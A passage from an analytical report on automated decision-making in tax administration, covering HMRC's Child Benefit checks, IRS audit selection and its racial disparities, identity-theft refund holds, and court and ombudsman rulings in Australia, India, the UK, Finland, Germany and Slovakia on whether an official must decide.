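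The scheme's error rate is therefore uncertain. On HMRC's July figures, 39% of the flags were correct. If a quarter of the 8,600 people were in fact eligible, that share would fall to about 30%. But some people who lived abroad may have kept the benefit by telephoning, since HMRC did not ask callers for documents. If 5% of the 14,400 people HMRC cleared were ineligible, and it classified everyone else correctly, the share would be 42%. The 8% figure from December is no better an estimate, because it covered mostly the easy cases. The pilot's 61% has the same weakness as the later figures, because in the pilot HMRC also ended the benefit of people who did not reply.

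Claimants who lose the benefit can ask HMRC to review the decision, a step called mandatory reconsideration that comes before an appeal. By April HMRC had reopened 507 cases it had first decided against the claimant, and the total number of cases counted as ineligible fell by about 300 between March and July. Reconsideration corrects some mistakes, but someone who never opened the first letter is unlikely to ask for it. HMRC could estimate the remaining errors by taking a random sample of cases where the claimant never replied and looking for other signs of residence, such as a child's attendance at a British school.

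The error rate also affects the savings. HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million. That is about £6,300 for each claimant it found ineligible, or over four years of payments for one child. If a quarter of the 8,600 were eligible, HMRC should have paid nearly £14 million of this.

Parents went without the benefit in the meantime. At the 2026–27 rates, a family with two children would be about £450 short after ten weeks. HMRC did not confirm that about 1,600 of the claimants were eligible until 2026, over two months after it stopped opening enquiries. It backdated the payments but could not tell the auditors how long reinstatement took on average. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. HMRC cited this low figure and the low number of complaints as reassuring. However, people had to show financial loss or distress to receive compensation, and many may just have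 been relieved to get their payments back.

### Who took the decisions

The National Audit Office reports that no single senior official was responsible for the scheme and that nobody formally assessed the risk of moving the payroll check. The workshop staff had "felt empowered" to make the change themselves. An internal audit that HMRC commissioned concluded in December 2025 that they had taken key decisions at too low a level, without enough scrutiny.

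HMRC had assessed the effects on different groups before the rollout and expected some eligible people to face a small administrative burden. It considered this better than asking every family to reconfirm its eligibility regularly. That comparison was reasonable if the burden was a single letter, but it did not account for the loss of income or the longer form. HMRC's performance measures counted ineligible claims and losses prevented, but did not directly measure what happened to eligible claimants.

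A government board that reviews data sharing meant to combat fraud had recommended the wider rollout. HMRC did not tell the board about the changes before final approval in July 2025, because it regarded them as internal matters that arose after the data had been shared. The auditors found that no rule required HMRC to report process changes after the pilot. The board said it would still expect to be told about major ones, and it now checks for them every year.

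HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making to open enquiries, suspend payments or end the benefit. Staff suspended payments manually, following guidance, and examined any evidence that claimants sent before they decided. This may well be an accurate account of who took each step. But although officials had the authority to reach a different result, when they suspended a payment they had only a travel match and the results of a few simple exclusions. The best evidence against the match was in the payroll system, which HMRC had decided these officials were not skilled enough to use.

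The defence is more convincing when a claimant replied, because the official then had bank statements or travel tickets to weigh. Without a reply, the official had little beyond the travel match, the lack of response and perhaps a payroll search that found nothing. Athow told the Treasury Committee that the travel data should not determine whether someone was eligible, but the data came close to doing so when claimants did not reply.

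In an internal report from November 2025, which The Detail obtained, HMRC maintained that the data sharing was working as expected and that about 64% of cases would prove ineligible. It also defended immediate suspension as a way of "prompting customers to contact us". Stopping the money probably did make people reply, but it meant withholding income from eligible families to get their attention. Like Australia's Robodebt scheme, it left people to disprove what the data appeared to show.

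### Parliament's response and the restart of 2026

The Treasury Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, called HMRC's approach "cavalier" and the loss of the checks a "costly error", according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. The Public Accounts Committee opened an inquiry, *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), and invited written evidence until 3 July 2026. No report from the inquiry appears to be public. The committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, has praised the pilot as innovative but called the rollout "poorly managed", according to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*.

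HMRC accepted all the auditors' recommendations. These include reassessing the risks if it cannot staff a scheme as planned, and monitoring what claimants experience as well as how much money it saves. It restarted the scheme in March 2026 with these changes:

- Staff check payroll records before they open an enquiry.
- Claimants have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and another month before it decides whether to end the benefit.
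- The matching includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys.
- HMRC excludes people in Northern Ireland who left through Ireland, and cases in which the child was born after the absence.
- The first form is shorter, and claimants need to send only two kinds of evidence, which they can upload online.

The month's notice is probably the most valuable change, because eligible parents who are wrongly matched now have some paperwork but lose no money if they reply in time. The payroll check spares some parents the paperwork. Claimants who don't reply to two letters still lose the benefit, so HMRC needs to find out how many of them have really left the UK. It was looking at other sources, including self-employed people's tax returns, but had not found one that reliably improved its judgement of where people live.

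At first HMRC opened only 50 enquiries a week. A separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff followed up letters with calls and texts. By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries, so it must have sped up well beyond the 100 a week it reached in April. It had closed about 650, and almost half of those claimants were ineligible. Marks presents this as an improvement on the 39% in the first rollout. It may be, but most of the cases were still open, and the first rollout showed that the result can change a lot depending on which cases HMRC closes first.

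Marks now expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million over five years that the government announced in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC proposes to search a longer period of travel data again. This time it plans to exclude absences that ended before the family claimed the benefit, and to avoid investigating the same person twice for the same reason.

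## The United States' selection of tax returns for audit and refund holds

The IRS, the American tax authority, audits well under 1% of individual tax returns and uses software to choose most of them. For some of the chosen returns, an examiner decides what to look into. For others, the IRS acts directly on a computer's ranking and sends the taxpayer a letter asking for proof. Many of these letters go to people on modest incomes who have claimed a refundable tax credit, which the IRS pays even if the claimant owes no tax. If they do not reply, the IRS refuses the credit, much as HMRC ended Child Benefit for parents who did not respond.

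### From a score to an examiner

Since 1969 the IRS has scored individual returns with a formula called the Discriminant Index Function. The formula relies on research audits, in which examiners check a random sample of returns almost line by line. A higher score means an audit is more likely to be worthwhile. In the past, employees called classifiers screened the highest-scoring returns and decided which items to audit, if any, and what kind of examiner should do the work.

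TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) describes how a machine-learning model replaced these classifiers. The model calculates an expected amount for each line of a return from its relationship to the other lines. If a self-employed plumber claims $25,000 in vehicle costs and the model calculates $8,000, the $17,000 difference gives that line a high risk score. An examiner receives the return with its three riskiest issues, and the examiner and a manager can drop any of them or add others.

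The IRS adopted the model because human classifiers had reached different conclusions about the same returns and the model did well enough against them in a controlled trial. The agency moved 14 classifiers to audit work, which it expected to add about $26 million a year in tax assessments. A classifier could conclude that nothing on a return needed an audit, but the model supplies three issues for every return it receives, so the examiner is now the first person to consider whether the score was misleading.

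The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that the IRS had no adequate process for checking whether its models worked better than the methods they replaced. It suggested comparing the issues a model recommended with the issues examiners pursued and the tax they recovered. The comparison would also show how often examiners depart from the model's recommendations and whether they are right to do so. The IRS agreed to monitor the models if staffing allowed.

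Classifiers still screen business returns. One model looks for anomalies in the returns of companies with assets of $10 million to $250 million, and the classifiers who review its selections do not see its scores, so the scores cannot influence them. Another model ranks very large partnerships. For the 2021 tax year, the IRS sent 150 partnership returns to classifiers and later audited 79 of them, plus three others. The remaining 71 may not have been audited because classifiers rejected them or because the IRS had too few examiners.

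The IRS has also tested a model that would choose which individual returns to audit. In a pilot, the audits it selected found more tax per hour of work than those selected by the existing method, but more of them ended with no change to the return. The IRS had not decided whether to adopt the model. Choosing between the two methods requires someone to decide which measure matters more.

### Audits that run by post

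The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) supports low- and middle-income workers and is worth most to those with children. In recent years, returns claiming it have made up around 40% or more of individual audits. The IRS selects most of these audited returns with a program called the Dependent Database, according to *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

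The program runs rule-based checks on each return, such as whether someone else has claimed the same child. It also compares the return with a federal register of child support and custody orders, and with Kidlink, which links children's Social Security numbers to those of their parents. A scoring model then ranks the flagged returns by risk. The IRS automatically selects returns from the top of the list until it reaches its planned number of audits, and no employee reviews the selection.

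The taxpayer then gets a letter asking for documents, such as proof that a child lived with them for more than half the year. The IRS usually withholds the credit until the audit ends. A taxpayer who disagrees with the result can appeal within the IRS or go to court.

GAO found weaknesses in the data and the scoring. Kidlink covers only parents, so it cannot confirm a grandmother's claim for a grandchild who lives with her, even though the law allows such claims. In 2011 the IRS judged the custody register too unreliable to justify refusing credits without an audit. The agency still uses it to choose whom to audit before paying, and those families wait for the money during the audit.

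Some risk scores varied by the taxpayer's sex and had not changed since 2001. The scoring model in use until 2024 could also score a return lower than one that broke only some of the same rules. GAO explains that the score depended on the sum of the broken rules' confidence values and the number of rules broken. If the score were a simple average of those values, a return that broke one rule with a value of 90 would score 90, while one that also broke a rule with a value of 60 would score 75.

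Human review comes after selection, and there is little of it. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that an audit of an EITC return without substantial business income cost the IRS an average of $23.09 in staff time. At $25 an hour, that would pay for 55 minutes, including any time spent reading the taxpayer's documents. The employees who conduct these audits have no part in writing the selection rules.

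### When nobody answers the letter

Between fiscal years 2017 and 2022, 25% to 36% of the audits selected by the Dependent Database ended because the taxpayer did not reply. The IRS calls these audits, and those in which the taxpayer replied but sent too little evidence, default audits. It counts default audits as audits that changed the return, which makes its selection look more accurate.

Suppose the IRS closes 100 audits. Thirty people never reply, 60 reply but had made a mistake, and 10 prove that their return was correct. The "no-change rate", the IRS's main measure of how well the program selects returns, is 10%, or 14% among the people who replied. If half of those who did not reply were also entitled to the credit, the IRS would have audited 25 people whose returns were correct.

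IRS officials told GAO that some people who do not reply are probably eligible, but that past research did not suggest there were many. This may be right, since someone who made up a claim has little reason to answer. But people with low incomes also move more often, may have limited English and may lack the bank records to prove their case. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply than others. It also estimated that counting non-replies as errors overstated the error rate by a similar amount for both groups.

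Failure to reply to an audit letter can also influence later audits, because the IRS uses past results to plan them. In recent years it has usually planned audits to maximise the money they protect or recover. When a claimant does not reply, the IRS can keep the refund at almost no cost, so relying on past results could lead it to audit more of the kinds of claimant who do not reply. GAO warned of this risk, and the pilot of the new scoring model gave that warning some support. The model had a lower no-change rate than the old one, but it also selected a high share of returns that ended in default. Like the Dutch childcare model, it may partly have learned to select people who struggle with paperwork.

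### Measuring a racial gap without data on race

The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so for a long time nobody could tell whether its audits fell more heavily on one racial group. Elzayn and colleagues, who included researchers from Stanford University, the IRS and the Treasury, estimated audit rates by race from about 148 million returns for the 2014 tax year and the 780,000 audits that followed.

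They estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood, using census areas of about 600 to 3,000 people. If *F*, *S* and *G* stand for the first name, surname and neighbourhood, the method assumes that

odds of being Black = prior odds × (*F* ratio) × (*S* ratio) × (*G* ratio),

where each ratio is how common the characteristic is among Black people divided by how common it is among others. For example, if 12% of the population is Black, the prior odds are 0.12 / 0.88, or 0.136. A first name three times as common among Black people, a surname twice as common and a neighbourhood four times as common would raise the odds to 3.27, which is a probability of 77%. The formula treats the three clues as independent within each racial group, which is not quite true, but the team got similar results using only neighbourhoods.

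They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. One method weights each return by the probability that the taxpayer is Black. It underestimates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same estimated probability. The other method fits a straight line relating the audit rate to that probability. It overestimates the gap if, within each racial group, people with a higher estimated probability face more audits, perhaps because they are poorer. The team tested both conditions on about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to voter records from North Carolina, where most voters state their race. Both conditions held, so the true gap probably lies between the two estimates.

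The IRS audited Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. In the lower estimate, the audit rates were 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. In the higher estimate, the gap was 1.34 points. The team found similar gaps in four other tax years between 2010 and 2018.

Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, and the IRS audits EITC claimants more than most people, but this explained only about a fifth of the racial gap in audit rates. Differences in audit rates between Black and other EITC claimants accounted for 70% to 73% of the gap, although other reasonable ways of dividing it put this share between 32% and 83%. The computer selected most of the audited claimants without knowing their race, so the team ruled out deliberate discrimination at that stage.

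### What the model was told to look for

In its EITC audit program, the IRS looks for people who have claimed too much in refundable credits. It could instead look for people who have underpaid the most tax for any reason, including those who hide business income. To test whether this choice mattered, Elzayn and colleagues took EITC returns from the random research audits and simulated different ways of choosing 1.45% of them, the share of EITC returns that the IRS actually audited. In some simulations, they ranked returns by the errors that examiners had found. In others, they ranked them by a model's predictions, because the IRS cannot know the errors before an audit.

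| Returns selected by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS in practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Actual unpaid tax of all kinds | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Predicted unpaid tax of all kinds | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The simulation came close to the gap between Black and other claimants in the IRS's real audits when the objective was to find overclaimed credits, but the gap reversed when the objective was to find all unpaid tax. The results differed because the two groups tended to make different mistakes. Examiners rejected at least one claimed child on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. The researchers suggest that lower marriage rates contribute to this difference, because someone who helps to support an unmarried partner's child usually cannot claim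 that child. The claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black.

The objective explains only part of the gap. Even ranking returns by actual overclaims produced a smaller gap than the IRS's selection did, and prediction errors may account for some of the difference. For example, birth records were more likely to lack the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers, which makes a father's honest claim harder to confirm.

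The main weakness of this test is that the researchers could not publish the IRS's selection model and had to build a substitute. However, the substitute used largely the same data, and government documents confirm that the IRS's program looks for overclaimed credits. The evidence that the objective contributed to the gap is therefore strong, though exactly how much it contributed is uncertain.

If the IRS changed its objective to finding all unpaid tax, returns with substantial business income would make up 93% of its EITC audits instead of 3%. Auditing one of these returns cost $369.70 in staff time, 16 times as much as auditing other EITC returns. Audits by letter cost less partly because they require less human judgement. The researchers estimate that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS would probably have to do fewer audits at first because it has too few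 trained examiners.

### The IRS's response

Elzayn and colleagues released their results in January 2023 and published them in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. In a May 2023 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, the IRS said its own initial findings supported the conclusion that it might be auditing Black taxpayers disproportionately. It stressed that it did not use race to select cases and never would. This was true but did not address the study's finding that the gap arose in a system without data on race.

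By September, the IRS (2023) had confirmed the study's general findings. It promised substantially fewer postal audits of the EITC and some other refundable credits in the 2024 fiscal year. It had also changed how its scoring used information about where children live, and was testing two alternative selection methods.

Doing fewer EITC audits narrows the gap in audit rates but doesn't make the selection fairer. If the IRS halved the number of these audits and selected them in the same way, the gap would halve, with 1.50% of Black claimants and 0.52% of others audited. Black claimants would still be nearly three times as likely to be audited. The changes to the scoring could reduce that ratio, and the IRS said its tests suggested they would reduce the disparity.

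GAO made six recommendations in 2024, and the IRS accepted them all. They include calculating the no-change rate without default audits, testing the selection program for bias and checking the reliability of the two family databases. GAO still lists all six as open, but its latest updates date from January 2025, when the IRS planned to finish much of the work that year.

### Refunds held by the identity-theft filters

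The IRS's identity-theft filters affect far more people than its audits do, selecting 4.4 million returns in 2024. Many of the selected returns are legitimate because this kind of theft is rare. TIGTA reports that the legitimate share fell from an average of 59% between 2018 and 2022 to 55% in 2023 and 52% in 2024.

The true share of false alarms may be higher than 52%, because some of the other 48% may also have been legitimate. By late December 2024, the IRS had identified about 2.4 million of that year's cases as legitimate returns and confirmed identity theft in only 185,000, about 4%. That left about 1.8 million in neither group, though the IRS was still reviewing cases. Many of these probably came from thieves who ignored the IRS's letter because they could not prove they were the taxpayer. Others may have come from real taxpayers who never received the letter or could not complete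 the check.

Software also corrects some mistaken holds. Every week, the IRS runs another analysis and releases returns that seem unlikely to involve identity theft, without verifying the filers' identities. It released almost 634,000 returns this way from 2023 to 2025. In 2024, it sent 3.7 million letters asking filers to verify their identities.

TIGTA reports that the IRS processed returns within 13 days on average after taxpayers proved their identity, but it did not measure how long taxpayers took to do so. The TaxBook's *National Taxpayer Advocate Issues Mid-Year Report to Congress* reports that the IRS flagged about 2.1 million returns in the 2025 filing season and typically took several months to resolve such cases. Both can be true if most of the delay comes before taxpayers prove their identity.

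Most people prove their identity online, according to IRS managers. Those who cannot may need to telephone. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Taxpayer Advocate Releases Fiscal Year 2026 Objectives Report to Congress* puts the level of service on the identity-check line at 29% in 2025, compared with the 87% the IRS reported for its main lines. CPA Practice Advisor's *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season* reports about 2.4 million calls to the identity-check line. Someone without internet access may therefore wait for a refund mainly because no employee answers the phone.

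The IRS argues that a false alarm is less harmful than a missed theft. If a thief's return gets through, the real taxpayer's case takes about 18 months to resolve. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate Issues MidYear Report to Congress* (2025) also criticises this delay. The filters stopped $4.2 billion in fraudulent refunds in 2024. These are good reasons to have filters, and even to accept many false alarms, but they do not justify leaving people unable to reach someone who can release their money.

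### More models and fewer people

The IRS began 2025 with about 102,000 employees and ended it with around 74,000, according to Accounting Today's *Taxpayer Advocate foresees tax season challenges at IRS*. The division that helps taxpayers lost 21% of its staff. At the start of the 2026 filing season, the National Taxpayer Advocate warned that people who had problems with their returns would have a harder time than the year before, Newsday (2026) reported.

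GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 uses of AI in the IRS's inventory in June 2025, up from ten in August 2022, with 77 still in development. The IRS's research unit, which helped to build the audit models, had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full- or part-time, and the IRS had no plan for replacing their skills. FedScoop reports that the unit spent over $58 million on AI in fiscal 2024 and planned to spend $32 million in fiscal 2026.

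The inventory also left out several tools that help build criminal cases, and over a quarter of its entries lacked information about how the tool would benefit the agency. Nobody was responsible for managing AI investments across the agency. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to measure what its AI tools achieve.

In June 2024 GAO reported that the IRS was testing AI models to choose returns for its research audits but had not finished documenting the models' key components and technical specifications. The IRS uses research audits to build its scoring formula, and Elzayn and colleagues used them to test the effect of changing the objective. If outsiders do not know how the models choose the sample, they will find it harder to tell whether the audit results apply to taxpayers in general.

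According to Particle News, a news aggregator, an IRS official told GAO that the agency might have to stop using one audit-selection model because fewer audits would provide less data to train it. The technology office had also paused support for ten of its 11 AI projects after half of its AI team left. Staff cuts could therefore leave the IRS with fewer working models and fewer people to check them. The cuts could also lead to more default audits if taxpayers who want to answer a letter cannot get help in time.

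## Courts and ombudsmen on whether an official must decide a tax case

When the IRS's software selects a tax-credit claim for audit, no employee reviews the choice, but a person still runs the audit. Many tax authorities also let software produce notices, assessments and penalties. Tax laws often give the power to issue these to "an officer" or "the Commissioner", because legislators wrote the laws when only a person could do so. Taxpayers have therefore asked courts whether a document that no official considered has legal force. Tax authorities usually answer that an official was responsible for the document, though Australia's tax office won a case by arguing the opposite.

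### The Australian letter that was not a decision

The Federal Court of Australia set out the facts in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late, and in November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) billed him for A$1,156,787, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the ATO to cancel the interest, and the request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart.

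After speaking to both men, Celantano typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The program produced a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name, agreeing to accept A$839,115 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that the letter said included interest. Celantano had not read it before it went out. He had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the ATO considered the interest, and he could not explain why the letter contained the sentence about interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time.

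The ATO later told Pintarich that the 2014 letter was a mistake, and in May 2016 it agreed to cancel only a very small part of the interest. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), Pintarich argued that the ATO had already used its power in that letter and could not decide again.

All three judges agreed with him that the letter meant he would owe nothing more if he paid the lump sum. But two ruled against him. In their view, a decision to cancel interest required both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act that expressed it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The two judges accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such cases were unlikely to arise often.

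Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer was doing his normal job and whether the outside world would understand the result as a decision. If Celantano had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing a typist's error, nobody would say that he had made no decision. Kerr warned that the majority's test let an authority disown a letter by saying that the text differed from what its officer had in mind, which the recipient cannot know. The ATO had disowned only part of the letter and still treated the payment deadline as a decision. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare, because Australian departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions.

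The dissent seems stronger, mainly because the majority's test gives authorities an incentive not to have officers check letters. A letter commits the authority if an officer reads and approves it, but the authority can still change its position if the officer does not read it. Kerr did not claim that authorities are bound by every mistake, and Australian law sometimes lets them treat an invalid decision as if it had never existed. However, the ATO chose not to argue that the letter was an invalid decision, and argued instead that there had been no decision at all.

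The High Court refused to hear an appeal in October 2018 (Campbell 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*). The journal article *‘It is a bad look’* takes its title from a senior ATO official's description of the refusal to cancel the interest. An officer who has reached a conclusion can still use a template to communicate it, so Stacks Law Firm read the case too broadly when it took it to mean that computer-generated letters could be unreliable. But a taxpayer cannot tell from the letter whether an officer reached a conclusion. Parliament can remove the doubt by passing a law that treats a program's decision as the agency's own, as it has done for the registration of business names.

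### The Indian order that cited invented rulings

In 2025, the Bombay High Court dealt with a tax officer who had reached a conclusion without checking the text that supported it. The company KMG Wires had declared an income of about 31 million rupees. The officer, who worked at India's National Faceless Assessment Centre, where taxpayers never meet the officials who handle their cases, assessed it at about 279 million. To justify part of the increase, the officer cited three court rulings that did not exist. The officer also wrote that a supplier had failed to answer an enquiry, although the supplier had replied with invoices and transport records.

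The judges set the order aside and sent the case back for a new decision. They warned that officials with powers like a judge's must verify what artificial intelligence produces before they use it. They also told the tax authority to notify the company of any rulings it meant to rely on. This may be the more practical protection, since the company has a strong incentive to look up the rulings.

Neither Celantano nor the Indian officer had checked the text that went out in the authority's name. The Australian court found no decision, which left the ATO free to demand more money, while the Indian court found a bad decision and cancelled it, which protected the taxpayer. Under the Indian approach, judges also do not have to establish which program wrote a passage. They can test the reasons against the evidence, as in the Canadian visa judgments.

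Anyone can easily expose an invented ruling by searching for it, but it is harder to spot a program's wrong summary of a real ruling, or a fluent paragraph about a company's accounts that does not match its ledgers. To verify such text, an official has to check each point against the ruling or ledger itself, which takes much of the time the program was supposed to save.

### British officers who set the criteria

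In the United Kingdom, a person must file a tax return if "an officer of the Board" (an HMRC official) gives them notice to do so. HMRC charged Nigel Rogers and Craig Shaw penalties for filing late. The First-tier Tribunal, the lowest tax court, cancelled the penalties because HMRC had not shown that a "flesh and blood" officer had given the notices. Neither man had made this argument.

HMRC appealed and explained how it issues the notices. A team of officers writes the criteria for who must file, and a computer searches HMRC's database for people who meet them. Other officers check 200 of the results by hand, and a contractor posts the paper notices. In *Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs v Rogers and Shaw* (2019), the Upper Tribunal held that officers had authorised all the notices by choosing the criteria, and that no officer had to look at an individual taxpayer.

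That reading is reasonable for a notice to file, which takes the recipient some time to deal with and which HMRC can withdraw. It would be harder to justify for a decision that required judgement. The check of 200 cases tests whether the computer applied the criteria correctly, so it would not reveal that the criteria picked out the wrong people. A tax specialist at the law firm that represented the two men objected in Out-Law, which the firm publishes, that Parliament did not appear to have meant "officer" and "HMRC" to be interchangeable.

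The government had already announced in October 2019 that it would change the law. Section 103 of the Finance Act 2020 allows HMRC to do anything that an officer can do under tax law, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise". Its examples include notices and some tax assessments and penalties. The section applies as if it had always been in force, except to taxpayers who had won on this point before 11 March 2020.

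In 2017, HMRC charged Peter Marano £574,422 for filing late. Its evidence was mostly computer records showing that it had sent the notice and the penalties. The Upper Tribunal found that this evidence would not have been enough under *Rogers and Shaw*, because it did not explain how any officer had been involved, but Marano still lost because of section 103. The Court of Appeal agreed in *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024) that HMRC no longer has to prove an officer's involvement if the notice is its own.

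Lady Justice Asplin added that Parliament had not intended section 103 to authorise artificial intelligence. Both sides accepted that HMRC had no computers that made decisions on their own, and the court left open whether the section would allow a process with no human involvement. The section's wording does not rule out either. A limit may also be hard to enforce, because a taxpayer who suspects that a machine-learning model chose the criteria can no longer make HMRC show that an officer chose them.

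### Finland's test of individual judgement

Finland's tax authority had also automated much of its work without a specific law. In November 2019 Maija Sakslin, a deputy parliamentary ombudsman, found this unlawful. She repeated her reasons in the Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia's *Lausunto* (2022), a statement from the ombudsman's office. The automation had no precise legal basis that took account of good administration, taxpayers' legal protection and officials' accountability. Finland's constitution makes officials answerable for the lawfulness of their actions, but no official personally makes an automated assessment.

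In one of the cases behind her decision, the authority's records were contradictory about which kind of tax a person had paid. The system sent several automatic requests for information, which did not resolve the contradiction. It then charged the taxpayer for tax they had already paid and added a 20% increase. The authority corrected this only after the taxpayer objected.

Finland's Parliament passed a general law, Finlands författningssamling's *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (2023), that took effect in May 2023. It lets software close a case that requires no individual judgement, or one in which an official has already made the judgements required. For example, software could tax a salary that an employer has reported. If the worker also claimed a deduction that depended on how much they used a room as an office, an official would have to assess that claim before the software finished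 the case.

The software must follow rules that people have written in advance. The decision must state that it was automated, and the person must be able to ask for reconsideration free of charge, unless the software granted what they wanted. Software generally may not decide these requests.

The government also proposed exceptions for tax and customs. In 2022 Sakslin criticised a draft that would have let software grant taxpayers' objections and impose penalties. She accepted that granting an objection did not endanger a taxpayer's legal protection, but feared that some people would go through both stages without any right to human involvement. She objected more firmly to the wording on penalties, which would have permitted automation even where a case called for discretion and let the authority set the limits in its own instructions. According to the government's draft, doing without the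 proposed automation would require 872 extra staff-years. Sakslin answered that efficiency could not justify departing from the constitution.

The bill sent to parliament still allowed automatic decisions on some objections. Mäenpää (2022) pointed out to the constitutional committee that this departed from the general rule, in *Hallituksen esitys automaattista päätöksentekoa verotus- ja tulliasioissa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi*. The Finnish Tax Administration has since said that the new legislation allows it to automate decisions on objections. It estimates that doing all its automated work by hand would take about 2,000 more staff and at least €110 million a year.

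Finnish Customs decided 96% of its 3.76 million cases automatically in 2022, and officials process some cases suitable for automation by hand to check quality. The Finnish Tax Administration distinguishes this kind of automation from AI, which it says can assist officials but never decide. Finnish law therefore allows a decision that no official has seen if people wrote the rules beforehand and the case fits them. This arrangement still relies on taxpayers to notice when a case did not fit. University of Helsinki researchers found citizens' views "conspicuously absent" from the drafting of the law, according to India Education Diary's *Empowering Citizens*.

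### Random selection in Germany

Since 2017, Germany's tax code has allowed fully automated assessment unless there is reason for an official to examine the return. Taxpayers can provide a reason themselves by writing in a free-text field, so they can reach an official before the assessment. In Finland, the right to reconsideration comes after the assessment.

The code also sets conditions for the software that sorts returns by risk. The software must send enough randomly chosen returns to officials for a full examination. Officials must also examine the returns that the software flags, and must be able to select others themselves. The authorities must regularly review whether the system works, but they may keep its rules secret.

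Checking randomly selected returns can reveal errors that the software misses. Suppose software assesses 100,000 returns alone, 5% of which contain an error, and officials examine 1,000 of them at random. If the officials find every error in the sample, they will find about 50, and the authority can estimate with 95% confidence that there are between 3,600 and 6,400 errors in total. If they work carelessly and find only 25, the estimate will be between 1,500 and 3,500, which excludes the true figure of 5,000. A larger sample checked just as carelessly would narrow the range without correcting for the missed errors.

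*Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the state audit office of Rhineland-Palatinate (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz), found that officials had examined randomly selected returns poorly, so the data used to evaluate the risk management system nationwide were unreliable. The state tax office answered that it had trained staff and explained to them that these cases served both quality control and deterrence.

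Bavaria had the same problem. The state's audit office, the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, insisted that work on random cases had to become much better, and in June 2023 a committee of the state parliament called for specific improvements. The finance ministry replied in November 2024 that it had covered the subject at a conference and in training, according to the audit office's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer*. Training may not be enough, because an official who opens a random case has no warning of an error in it and has other returns waiting, which creates an obvious temptation to hurry. A second official could re-examine some of the random cases to measure how many errors the first one missed.

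German officials also influence the automation by assigning taxpayers to risk classes. According to the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfaellen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021), the class affects how closely officials examine a return and makes fully automatic assessment easier. Officials are supposed to reconsider the class when the software warns of a possible tax loss or when new information casts doubt on the taxpayer's reliability. If they do not, the taxpayer may continue to avoid closer examination because of an old judgement. Citing serious defects, Bavaria's auditors recommended suspending the classes until the state had established whether they were worth the cost.

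These findings come from state auditors because the states run most of Germany's tax offices. In 2012 the federal auditors told the Bundestag that the tax offices still could not guarantee lawful tax assessments for employees, even with risk software. That report predates the current rules, so it is weak evidence of how well they work. But it is a reminder that officials who examine every return under pressure do not necessarily apply the law better than software does.

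### Slovakia's conditions for risk scores

Slovakia's Constitutional Court considered an earlier stage, the use of software to choose whom to suspect. Slovak businesses must connect their tills to eKasa, a tax authority system that receives data on every receipt. The authority could use the data to score businesses by risk. Members of parliament challenged the law, and the court ruled on it in 2021.

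The judges allowed automated risk scoring only if the law contained safeguards. People must be able to find out that the system exists and what it does. A business must be able to learn why it received an unfavourable result and to contest it. Independent supervisors must check the system as a whole, because some faults cannot be seen in a single case. The judges warned against an impersonal state that cannot explain its decisions and in which nobody is responsible for them.

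For example, software might give a café a high score because its takings halved in August. The owner can explain that she closed for repairs, but only if somebody tells her that August was the problem. She cannot discover that the software makes the same mistake with thousands of seasonal businesses, but a supervisor who can compare scores across businesses might. The Dutch tax authority's childcare model would have failed this test, since neither the parents nor the officials who reviewed their claims knew why it had selected them.

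### What counts as an official having decided

| | What makes the result the authority's decision | When an official must consider the individual case |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | An officer reaches a conclusion and expresses it, unless a statute lets a program decide | Before the decision |
| India | An officer issues an order and is responsible for its reasons | Before the order, including a check of any AI-produced text |
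| United Kingdom | HMRC issues the document | Section 103 does not require it |
| Finland | Software applies rules that people wrote in advance | When the case needs individual judgement, and usually when the person objects |
| Germany | Software assesses a return that gives no reason for an official to examine it | When the software, chance, an official or the taxpayer's free text selects the return |
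| Slovakia | The 2021 ruling covered risk scores, for which someone must be responsible | When a business contests its score |

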